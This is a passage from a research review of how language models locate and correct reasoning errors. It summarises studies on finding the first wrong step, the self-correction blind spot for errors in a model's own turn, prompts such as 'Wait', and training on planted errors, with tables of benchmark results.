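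PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. The first mistake in its solution is the fourth step, which gives the order as credulity, phone, ponderosa and leaves out "hypochlorite".

Five models read the solutions and had to give the number of the first wrong step, or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly for 52.9% of solutions. GPT-4-Turbo reached 48.3%, PaLM 2 24.7% and GPT-3.5 14.8%, each with the best of the prompting methods tried on it. All the models except PaLM 2 were reading another model's work, so their scores don't measure how well they locate their own mistakes.

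More thorough checks found more mistakes but also raised more false alarms. On word sorting, GPT-3.5 located none of the mistakes when it judged a whole solution at once, but it correctly identified all the flawless solutions. When it reasoned about each step separately, it located 15% of the mistakes but identified only 21% of the flawless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra reply gives the model another chance to report a mistake.

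### Restarting just before the mistake

Next, a program used the true locations of the mistakes to repair PaLM 2's solutions. It deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write that step again with some randomness. If the new step was identical to the old one, PaLM 2 tried again, up to eight times. PaLM 2 then completed the solution. The program did not change solutions without mistakes. For comparison, Tyen and colleagues also restarted solutions from randomly chosen steps. The table gives percentages.

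| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

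PaLM 2 fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true location of the mistake as when given a random location. Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding the mistake is the main bottleneck in self-correction.

The repairs also made some right answers wrong. When given the true mistake locations, the program restarted only solutions that contained a mistake, so PaLM 2 had reached those answers through faulty reasoning. Such answers are common in this collection. On logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 right answers came from a solution with a mistake. In the word-sorting example, too, the final answer lists all four words in the right order despite the mistake. The loss percentages are rough estimates because there were so few right answers. For word sorting, the 11.1% is five lost answers.

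The break-even condition applies here too. At the rates for shuffled objects, restarting helps only if fewer than about 87% of first answers are right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that it would raise an accuracy of 50% on this task to 68.6%, but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. A strong model that lost right answers at the same rate could therefore become less accurate even if it knew exactly where its mistakes were.

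The program also gave PaLM 2 more help than a person pointing at a mistake would. It selected which solutions to leave unchanged, removed the faulty text and rejected repeats of the same step. To correct a solution, PaLM 2 only had to solve the rest of the problem again from the last correct step. It did not have to read or explain its mistake.

Imperfect error locations can still be useful. When Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of different accuracy, gains exceeded losses on most tasks once the locator was right about 60 to 70% of the time. They also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in four of the puzzles and tested it on the fifth, holding out each puzzle in turn. It beat the large model in four of the five tests, but its best score was 37.7%.

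### Locating errors with the right solution in view

A model might fail to locate a mistake because it can't solve the problem. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, removed this difficulty by showing models a correct reference solution. They used 1,002 wrong student solutions to school maths problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder ones. In the first version of the task, each model saw only the problem and the wrong solution, and had to name the first wrong step. In the second, it also saw the reference solution. In the third, it used the reference solution to correct the student's, then compared the corrected solution with the original. The table gives the percentage of errors each model located in each version.

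| Model | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 18.3 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 → 49.5 → 61.3 | 19.6 → 24.1 → 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1 → 58.0 → 64.2 | 24.5 → 34.2 → 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 → 62.4 → 64.8 | 24.1 → 39.5 → 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 → 63.6 → 64.6 | 39.3 → 43.7 → 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 → 64.1 → 63.7 | 42.5 → 49.7 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 → 30.4 → 19.1 | 21.9 → 28.5 → 21.5 |

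A reference solution helped most models locate errors, but none located more than about 64% of them with it, even in school maths. One reason is that the reference may use a different method from the student's. In one example, the student's solution has six steps and an unknown *x*, while the reference has three steps and no unknown, so the model can't compare them line by line. A corrected version of the student's solution that keeps the same method is easier to compare.

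Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve maths problems, got worse with help. In one case, it copied the student's first error into its "corrected" solution, then added contradictory values of *x* further down to reach the right final answer. It could solve the same step correctly when it worked on the problem alone. Across all the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to locate an error in it.

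Newer models still have trouble finding the first error, though the tasks differ. In *PRISM-Bench* (2025), GPT-5 found the first wrong step in 52.6% of solutions to visual puzzles, while an open model with 7 billion parameters found it in 57.0%. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tested models on the records of agents that use tools. Gemini 3 Flash Preview judged 81.6% of the steps correctly but found the first error in 65.8% of cases.

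The first error may be harder to find than later ones because it can look reasonable when it occurs. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a checker going through a solution step by step may object only when the consequences appear, and the step it names may come well after the one that caused the error. Similarly, Srivatsa and colleagues found that when a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to place the error much later than it occurred.

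Tyen's bottleneck may also depend partly on how a model formats its reasoning. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write separate, clearly bounded thoughts instead of continuous text. This made it easier for them, especially the larger ones, to locate their own errors, go back and try again from there. When an answer key identified the wrong solutions, the method improved on ordinary chains of thought by 20 to 40%. For models working without the key, the paper reports only a net gain from self-correction.

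### Correcting with someone else's critique

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found in *CriticEval* that fixing errors was easier than finding them. They tested 35 models on nine tasks, from translation to coding. GPT-4 scored the models' written work from 1 to 10, using human-checked examples as a guide. The average score was 7.12 for correcting a response, 4.89 for giving feedback on one and 4.58 for comparing two.

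However, these scores overstate how well models correct answers on their own, because the prompt included feedback that people had checked and revised. Lan and colleagues also had models correct answers using the models' own feedback or no feedback. For maths and coding, they measured the share of corrected answers that were right.

| Feedback in the prompt | Score out of 10 on other tasks | Right answers on maths and coding |
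|---|---|---|
| Checked by people | 7.12 | 43.7% |
| The model's own | 5.48 | 13.0% |
| None | 5.16 | 14.4% |

So models corrected errors easily only after someone else had found them. On maths and coding, they did slightly worse with their own feedback than with none. Feedback from a better critic helped. For example, Llama-2 70B corrected 5.3% of these answers with its own feedback and 12.5% with feedback from InternLM2-20B, another open model.

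This supports Tyen's conclusion, but the human-checked feedback did more than point out errors. Lan and colleagues define good feedback as including suggestions for fixing them, and the writers of this feedback had the right answers to the maths and coding problems. Some models may therefore have needed only to follow the suggestions.

### Fixing errors without flagging them

Yin Li tested three models on 500 of the more complex problems from the school maths set and found that models that flagged more of their errors did not tend to fix more. This suggests that a model need not find an error before fixing it. GPT-3.5, which had flagged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions, fixed only 45 when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku, which had flagged only 15 of its 148, fixed 43.

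Li reports only these totals, so we don't know how many errors each model both flagged and fixed. But the totals set limits. GPT-3.5 flagged 92 more errors than it fixed, so it must have flagged at least 92 that it didn't fix. Haiku fixed 28 more than it flagged, so at least 28 of its fixes were of errors it hadn't flagged. The full ranges are:

| | GPT-3.5 (168 errors) | Claude 3 Haiku (148 errors) |
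|---|---|---|
| Flagged and fixed | 14 to 45 | 0 to 15 |
| Flagged and not fixed | 92 to 123 | 0 to 15 |
| Not flagged but fixed | 0 to 31 | 28 to 43 |
| Neither | 0 to 31 | 90 to 105 |

The flags and fixes came from separate prompts. Haiku fixed at least 28 solutions that it did not call incorrect when asked for a verdict. But the prompt that produced the fixes told it to check each step and correct any errors, so it may have noticed some of these mistakes then. A model can therefore fix an error it missed in a separate check, but these results don't show that it can fix an error without noticing it.

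Li's study doesn't report a false-alarm rate. It also tested corrections only on wrong answers, so we don't know whether the models would have become more accurate overall. For GPT-3.5 to improve, it would have had to change fewer than 45 of its 332 right answers to wrong ones. Li treats locating errors as a separate ability but gives no score for it.

### When a location hint makes things worse

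Li also gave the models a hint about where the error was. With the hint, GPT-3.5 fixed 26 errors instead of 45, and Haiku fixed 19 instead of 43. Li writes that hints hurt all three models, but the paper's table shows that the third, DeepSeek-Chat, went from five fixes to eight.

This can be reconciled with the finding of Tyen and colleagues that error locations helped on every task, because they supplied the correct locations. Li's locations came from the same model that had made the error, and many may have been wrong, since GPT-3.5 located fewer than 15% of the mistakes in Tyen's puzzles.

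In the candle problem, the model wrote 5 × 16 = 96 and then 96 − 12 = 84. Suppose a hint wrongly places the error in the subtraction. The model checks that step, finds that 96 − 12 is 84, and has no reason to change its answer. Without the hint, it might have checked the whole problem and found that 5 × 16 is 80. A hint that gives the wrong location can therefore be worse than no hint, because it directs the model away from the real error.

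The two experiments also used error locations differently. Tyen's program deleted the error, so PaLM 2 continued from correct steps. Li's models still had the whole wrong solution in their prompt, which Li suggests may have anchored them to the original reasoning.

Chen and colleagues, who planted false statements in models' reasoning in 2026, still consider finding an error the harder part of self-correction. Their experiments supply the error's location, so they test only what happens after it is found. The team didn't measure how often a model would "correct" a true statement that a detector had wrongly flagged.

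### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

DeepSeek-Chat was the most accurate of the three models (94.0%) but fixed the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, compared with 26.8% for GPT-3.5 and 29.1% for Haiku. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox. Li's explanation, the error-depth hypothesis, is that weaker models make more shallow errors, such as arithmetic slips, which they can fix by checking again, while stronger models make fewer errors but a larger share of deep ones, such as misreading the question.

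In support, Li reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation errors, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models classified their own errors, and a model that can't find an error may not be able to say what kind it is. DeepSeek's shares of 44%, 33% and 22% also don't match any way of dividing its 30 errors into three groups. They would fit 9, 18 or 27 errors, so the shares may cover only some of the 30.

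The paradox is uncertain. DeepSeek fixed only five of 30 errors, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate, 6% to 35%, contains GPT-3.5's entire interval of 20% to 34%.

Some apparent errors may also be faults in the test. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) examined 200 apparently faulty GPT-4 solutions to school maths problems and kept only 74, discarding the rest because the question or reference answer was poor, or because GPT-4 had reached the right answer but presented it wrongly. As a model improves, faulty questions are likely to make up more of its remaining apparent errors, and checking its answers won't fix those. Li didn't report looking for such cases.

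### Solving the problem again

When a model fixes an error it did not flag, the simplest explanation is that it solved the problem again. If the first error happened by chance, a second attempt may avoid it.

Re-solving would also explain why more rounds helped. Li gave the models up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, and reports the highest correction rate reached in any round: 67.9% for GPT-3.5, 60.8% for Haiku and 20.0% for DeepSeek. If each round were a new attempt with the same chance of success as the single correction, three attempts would fix about 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Haiku's and 42% of DeepSeek's. The measured rates for GPT-3.5 and Haiku are close to these estimates. DeepSeek did much worse, which suggests that it failed repeatedly on the same few problems. Either deep errors or faulty questions could explain this.

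To test this explanation, researchers would need a control in which the model solves the problem again without seeing its first answer. If it gets as many problems right this way as it does by checking its old answer, the checking adds nothing. The new attempt also needs some randomness or a different prompt, because at Li's temperature setting of zero, the same prompt would usually produce the same wrong answer.

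*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to providing this control. GPT-4o-mini had up to three tries at revising its wrong answers to a set of 500 maths problems. When told only that its answer was wrong, it corrected 16.9%. When the prompt also marked the errors, which much stronger models had located, it corrected 20.3%. Marking the errors helped most on the first try, raising the rate from 8.5% to 14.4%.

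In a separate test on wrong answers of the same kind, the researchers generated ten candidate solutions for each problem. At least one was right for 56.4% of the problems. If every problem had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 8% per attempt, because 1 − 0.92¹⁰ is about 56%. Three fresh attempts would then succeed on about 22% of problems. If some problems are easier than others, the figure for three attempts would be higher, because the model would solve more of them in its first few attempts.

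So three fresh attempts would probably do at least as well as three revisions, even when the model is given the true error locations. Both figures count a problem as solved if any of the three answers is right, so neither measures whether the model can pick out the right one. The estimate assumes that the two tests used the same problems and that the ten solutions were independent of one another. The result suggests that seeing its old solution helped GPT-4o-mini little and may have misled it.

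In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), GPT-3.5 also fixed more of its errors on a hard version of the school maths set by generating new solutions (46.6%) than by using Reflexion (10.5%). Both methods used an answer key to identify the wrong answers. But the new solutions were also guided by a memory of earlier reflections, which could account for much of the difference.

Starting again can also work better than repairing the first wrong step. *LEMMA* (2025) contrasts a clever solution to a maths problem with a brute-force one that begins correctly but leads to long calculations. If the model corrects its first slip in the brute-force solution, it still has to do the remaining calculations and may slip again. The researchers therefore also had a teacher model write completely new solutions for the training examples.

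### Recovering without mentioning the error

A model can also recover from a mistake while it is still writing, without mentioning the error. Yee and colleagues studied this in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They took school maths problems that each model had solved correctly, changed a number in the model's chain of thought, deleted everything after the change, and let it continue.

One problem asks how many barrels of wine Josie's 10-acre farm produces if each acre yields 5 tons of grapes and each ton makes 2 barrels. The researchers changed the yield in the reasoning from 5 to 7. The model continued with "10 acres * 5 tons/acre = 50 tons" and reached the right answer, 100. It used the yield from the question without mentioning the 7.

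Yee and colleagues call a recovery faithful if the text supports the right answer, and unfaithful if the right value appears without a clear explanation. The table gives results for the harder of their four problem sets, as percentages of all responses. The planted number was either 1 or 101 too high.

| Model | Size of error | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 79.0 | 50.7 | 28.4 |
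| GPT-4 | 101 | 97.8 | 81.1 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 67.7 | 2.7 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 89.7 | 1.8 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 31.7 | 2.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 79.3 | 7.0 | 72.3 |

All three models recovered more often from large errors than from small ones. Claude 3 Opus hardly ever gave a clear explanation.

A recovery can be labelled faithful without mentioning the error. The main text says that faithful recoveries identify the error, but the appendix also counts responses as faithful if they silently redo the calculation or state the right value straight after the wrong one. The unfaithful column therefore gives a minimum for recoveries that don't acknowledge the error. When the errors were small, at least 96% of Claude's recoveries didn't acknowledge them.

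Prompting the models to look for mistakes changed what they wrote more than how often they were right. When Yee and colleagues added "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes" to the prompt, Claude's faithful recoveries on the same problems rose from 3.2% to 15.9% of responses, while its total recoveries rose from 69.5% to 76.8%. They argue that faithful and unfaithful recoveries come from different mechanisms, because changes to the prompt or the error often affected the two differently.

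The models could already solve the problems in which these errors were planted, so recovery was easier than it would be if they lacked the knowledge to solve them. It was also easier when the right number was still available. On the same problem set, GPT-4 recovered from 95% of errors in copying an earlier number and 79% of errors in a newly calculated number. When the wrong result appeared twice, it recovered only 26% of the time.

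Recovery could also be incomplete. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more than Carmen, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The researchers changed Samantha's total from $125 to $123 in both places where it appeared, which made Daisy's total $173. The model then added $100, $125 and $173, and answered $398. It had corrected Samantha's total without saying so but kept the error in Daisy's.

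## Why do models correct an error in someone else's text and miss it in their own?

A model fixes a mistake more easily when it knows where the mistake is. It may also treat the same mistake differently depending on who seems to have made it, as in Tsui's example of the sum 1 + 1. One plausible explanation is that the model handles text in its own turn differently from outside text. Another is that its own mistakes are harder for it to detect, because whatever led it to write them also makes them look right. An experiment that plants the same error in both the model's turn and outside text tests only the first explanation, because the model wrote neither copy.

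### The same error in two places

Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to find out whether models that leave an error in place could have corrected it. The easiest of its three sets has 286 questions, such as which letter comes after A, each with an obviously wrong answer. The second has 1,313 school maths problems, each with a correct solution that GPT-4.1 rewrote to contain one mistake and reach a wrong answer. The third has 448 harder maths problems, with solutions in which another language model made a genuine mistake.

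Each model saw every error twice, once in the user's message and once in its own turn, and then continued writing. A separate language model checked whether it reached the right final answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's message and 30% of the time when the error is in its own turn, the blind spot is 1 − 30/80, or 62.5%. A model that does equally well in both cases has a blind spot of zero.

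Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives the average percentage of correct final answers.

| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 |
| School maths | 88.1 | 18.3 |
| Harder maths | 62.0 | 20.0 |

Two closed models from Anthropic had smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn, so lack of knowledge can't explain the gap. The gap also appeared outside maths. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, from the dataset of Tyen and colleagues, Qwen3-14B was right 99.6% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 9.6% of the time when the error was in its own turn.

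The averages combine models with very different correction rates. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-32B, answering without a chain of thought, corrected 0.4% (one of 286).

The blind spot is also a ratio, so it can be large when a model corrects few errors in either place. On the harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 2.0% of the time when the error was in its own turn and 18.1% when it was in the user's message. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model failed on about 82% of the problems when the error was in the user's message, so most of its failures had nothing to do with whose turn the error was in.

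The two conditions differ in more than the role label. A model that has given a wrong answer in its own turn has finished its task and can end the turn, but when the wrong answer is in the user's message, the model has to reply, and the obvious reply involves working out the answer. Models may therefore correct some users' errors by solving the problem again, without inspecting the error. Tsui acknowledges that this design can't vary the role label and the position in the conversation separately.

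### Too few corrections in the training data

Tsui attributes the difference to the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, in which models rarely see anyone correct their own mistakes. People who write example answers for this training usually write polished ones. To measure how often the examples include corrections, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight training datasets. In five collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the median example contained none of these words. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170.

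A difference in word counts doesn't show that the missing corrections cause the blind spot, so Tsui tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B for two passes on 5,306 reasoning traces that contained corrections. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after training.

| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own turn | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 82.9 → 8.8 |
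| School maths | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 97.1 → 34.7 |
| Harder maths | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 88.9 → 21.2 |

On average, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about maths, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical facts.

The improvement is real but smaller than the last column suggests, because on two of the three sets the model got worse at handling errors in the user's message, which also lowers the ratio. If those scores had not dropped, the blind spot after training would have been about 22% on the trivial questions and 44% on school maths. A model trained on the traces also learns to reason at length before answering. Tsui attributes a large share of the effect to the corrections in the traces, but notes that even the plain solutions in this data rule out wrong options one by one, which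 resembles correction.

Reasoning models, which are trained on long chains of thought with many corrections, had little or no blind spot. Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow a direct comparison because the same parameters can answer with or without a long chain of thought. Averaged over the three sets, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of the errors in its own turn without a chain of thought and 89.4% with one.

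### What "Wait" does

The blind spot also shrank without any training when a program added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own turn and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, to about 7%. Accuracy on school maths rose from 18.3% to 79.6% with "Wait", to 61.1% with "But" and to 60.2% with "However". With "Wait", several ordinary models came close to the scores of their reasoning counterparts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 went from 56.7% to 90.2%, compared with 90.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

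These gains are good evidence that the models could have corrected most of the planted errors, but weaker evidence that "Wait" would help in practice, because every answer in the benchmark is wrong. On 142 of the 286 trivial questions, the model only has to choose between two options, such as whether 2 or 5 is larger. A model that always switched its answer after "Wait" would get all of these right without checking anything. Switching can't explain the gains on maths, where there are many possible answers. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often "Wait" makes a model change a correct answer to a wrong one, so it can't show whether adding the word would make a model more accurate overall.

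### A direction for "my turn"

Tsui also searched the models' activations for the source of the gap. For each planted error, Tsui recorded the activations at the error's last token, once with the error in the model's own turn and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two recordings is a vector that Tsui calls the conversational-role direction. Directions computed from different question sets were similar, so the direction depends little on what the error is about.

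If this direction affects correction, removing some of it should lead the model to treat its own error more like a user's. Tsui computed the direction from school maths problems and subtracted multiples of it at one layer in each of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Subtracting three times the direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on school maths with errors in its own turn from 1.9% to 25.8%. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left accuracy at 1.9%, and adding the role direction lowered it to zero. Subtracting the role direction also raised accuracy on the trivial questions, from 13.6% to 48.6%.

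So the model's representation of whose turn it is causally affects whether it corrects an error. This explains only part of the difference, because 25.8% is still far below the 65.2% that Llama reached with the same errors in the user's message. Larger multiples had mixed effects. At a multiple of five, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions fell back to 27.3%, and it sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's message before correcting the error, as if its own answer had come from a user.

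"Wait" seems to work in some other way, because it barely moves the activations along the role direction. Tsui measured a shift equivalent to a multiple of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-7B, while the effect above came from a multiple of three. Tsui suggests that models learn from ordinary text that a re-examination usually follows a word like "Wait".

### Changing the source of a false claim

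In their 2026 experiments on role labels, Chen and colleagues planted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's reasoning and varied where it seemed to come from while keeping its exact wording. In the control condition, the prompt then told the model to check its reasoning, name any wrong intermediate result and correct it. In the other conditions, a second copy of the claim appeared before this instruction, as a user's message, as the output of a calculator tool, or in a block labelled "memory" in a system message.

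For each task, each model got 30 problems on which it had not corrected the false claim when it simply carried on. The table shows on how many of the 30 the model explicitly called the claim wrong.

| Model and task | No second copy | User's message | Tool output | Memory block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 5 | 13 | 13 | 21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0 | 18 | 1 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 28 | 8 | 23 |
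| GPT-4o, maths | 12 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 16 | 28 | 27 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 20 | 22 | 20 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 23 | 28 | 24 | 28 |

Ten of the 12 combinations had at least one statistically significant gain, and these gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine still had one after a correction for the large number of comparisons. The two that had no significant gain even before the correction, including the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B, already flagged most errors in the control condition. DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim in all 57 of its trials, including the control trials.

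Each of the 30 problems counts for 3.3 percentage points, and the results vary between runs. When Chen and colleagues reran the control condition for Qwen2.5-72B on the same problems at temperature zero, the model flagged nine errors instead of five. A difference of a few problems between two kinds of label therefore means little, but a jump from zero to 28 is clearly meaningful.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the second copy points the model to a particular statement, and the control condition has no second copy. Part of the gain could come from showing the model where the error is, which Tyen and colleagues found helps a lot on its own. To separate the effects, Chen and colleagues ran several more tests with Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems. One, a wrapper ladder, put progressively more around the second copy: brackets, then a short prefix, then a pair of tags, and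 finally the memory block. The table combines the ladder with the other tests.

| Where the second copy appears | Errors flagged |
|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% |
| Inside the model's own reasoning | 23.3% |
| System message, nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| In square brackets, no role | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE", no role | 36.7% |
| Between two meaningless tags, no role | 40.0% |
| System message, tag "note" | 50.0% |
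| System message, tag "context" or "reference" | 53.3% |
| System message, tag "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| System message, tag "memory" | 70.0% |

Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning raised the rate by 6.7 points, which could be chance. Pointing at the error therefore explains little of the gain here. Marking the repeated claim with brackets or tags brought the rate to between 33% and 40%. The memory block added another 30 points, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the role.

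The tests with different tags complicate that conclusion. A system message with a nonsense tag did no better than plain brackets, although it had the same role label as the memory block. Most of the extra 30 points came from the word "memory". For this model at least, the role label seems to matter less than words that identify the kind of source. Chen and colleagues ran these tests on only one model and one task, so the explanation may differ for the user's message, which raised the rate on many tasks without any tag.

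Chen and colleagues also tried putting "Wait" before the claim in the user's message. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B flagged 12 errors with "Wait" and 13 without it, and Llama-3.3-70B flagged 17 with it and 18 without it. They conclude that the effect comes from the label and that the word is incidental. But Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own turn, where it stops the model from ending the turn and becomes the start of its next sentence. In a user's message, it does neither, so this experiment doesn't test Tsui's explanation.

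### Correcting without saying so

Models may find their own errors but not mention them. The flagging rates above don't count errors that a model fixes without comment, and the results changed when Chen and colleagues also scored the final answers.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-72B: flagged | Qwen2.5-72B: right answer | Llama-3.3-70B: flagged | Llama-3.3-70B: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second copy | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
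| User's message | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Tool output | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Memory block | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B got 21 of 30 answers right without once mentioning the false claim. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant. With the memory block, Llama's flagging rate reached 86.7% but its accuracy was at its lowest, though only four problems below the control. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that writes down a replacement value sometimes commits to a wrong one. The gains of 23 to 93 points are therefore in how often models report an error, and they don't show that changing the label makes answers more accurate.

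A silent fix might mean that the model noticed the false product and used 80 without comment, or that it re-solved the problem and never looked at the earlier line. The final answer would be the same either way. Chen and colleagues favour an account closer to re-solving. In their view, training teaches a model to respond to statements from users and tools, but not to treat a line of its own reasoning as a statement it can reject. Tests of Qwen2.5-72B support this. Under three prompts that told it to distrust its earlier reasoning, or to restate and verify it, the model recomputed the answer correctly but flagged the error in at most 23.3% of cases.

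Silent correction explains much less of Tsui's result. Tsui scored the final answer, so a model that fixed an error without mentioning it would have counted as successful. When the error was in their own turn, the models reached the right answer on school maths only 18.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues also found an effect on answers. On maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had originally solved, it adopted a false claim as its answer 83.3% of the time when the claim came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when the same claim came from an outside source. In these cases the model neither reported the error nor avoided it. It might still have detected the error internally, but its text shows no sign of that.

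### When the error really is the model's own

An experimenter can plant the same error in someone else's text or in the model's own answer, but planted errors are often in problems that the model can solve, whereas natural errors come from problems that it has just failed to solve.

Tsui tested this with natural errors from three small models, taken from two existing collections. The blind spot formula is useless here because the models had left all these errors uncorrected. Their accuracy with the error in their own turn is therefore zero by definition, and the blind spot is 100% if they correct even one error from a user. Tsui instead put each error in the user's message and counted how many the model now corrected. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and the collection.

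Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer for 89.5% of the school maths errors planted in a user's message, but for only 6.4% (11 of 172) of its own errors on maths problems. Difficulty explains part of this gap, because some of the problems it got wrong were at olympiad level. Without those problems, the three models still corrected only 10.5% to 12.5% of their own errors.

Tsui treats 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum because it counts only errors that the models demonstrably could correct. The remaining errors could reflect missing knowledge or a failure to use it. Some of the successes could also be lucky second attempts, because the test did not compare them with fresh attempts at the problem. Changing who appeared to have made the error led the models to correct about one natural error in ten or fewer. For these small models, the 64.5% blind spot is therefore a poor guide to how often a different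 role label would help with a real mistake, as Tsui acknowledges.

A study of reasoning about sound suggests that a model can have more trouble recognising its own mistakes even when the role label plays no part. For *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,872 chains of reasoning that six audio models had written about recordings, and marked the wrong steps. The same six models then judged the steps, reading every chain as outside text, whether or not they had written it. Four of the six did worse on their own chains than on those of other models. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Step-Audio-R1, the two best judges among the open models.

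Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model may use the same flawed assumptions when it writes and when it judges. The strongest models might also make subtler errors that any judge would find harder to catch. A fairer test would compare how well other models judge the same reasoning chains.

### Why practising on planted errors doesn't carry over

If models lack examples of correction, one possible remedy is to plant errors in training solutions and teach the model to correct them. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles.

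The researchers inserted one to four errors into a fifth of the training solutions. Each error was a wrong step, such as an addition with a missed carry, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the model to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

The planted errors were realistic. Wu and colleagues collected 100 multiplication errors from each model after it had been trained only on correct solutions. When their error generator produced 10,000 candidates per error, it exactly reproduced at least 95% of the collected errors.

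The models learned to recognise planted errors but often missed natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors in sudoku and 8% of the natural ones. For Gemma 3 on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. The natural errors came from a second version of each model, trained only on correct solutions, so they are close to the model's own errors but not identical. Accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for Gemma 3.

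Whether a model notices an error probably depends on the error's context as well as its form. The generator placed mistakes at random points, including steps that the model would normally get right. A model makes its own mistakes where the wrong step looks most probable to it. The same wrong sum may therefore stand out in one solution and look plausible in another. Sudoku also rules out the simpler explanation that checking a step is as hard as producing it, because a sudoku move is easy to check against the rules and the models still missed most of the natural errors.

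In multiplication, Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, so for 38 errors in every 100 it identified a mistake and then failed to write the correct step. Wu and colleagues write that in such cases the model almost always repeated the original wrong step, but they report exact repetition in only a quarter of all failed corrections, which would be about 15 of those 38. They suggest that the model may have learned to compute a step and to check it as separate processes, without learning to use the result of the check to compute something different. Sampling with more randomness barely changed the correction rate.

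These results weaken the practical case for Tsui's fine-tuning experiment, because Tsui tested the trained model only on planted errors and on errors from other models. Llama-3.1-8B might do better on its own mistakes than the models of Wu and colleagues did, since it is several times larger and the 5,306 traces included corrections that a reasoning model had made to its own work, but nobody has shown that it does. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the model trains on errors it has just made.

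### Errors from other people also go unchallenged

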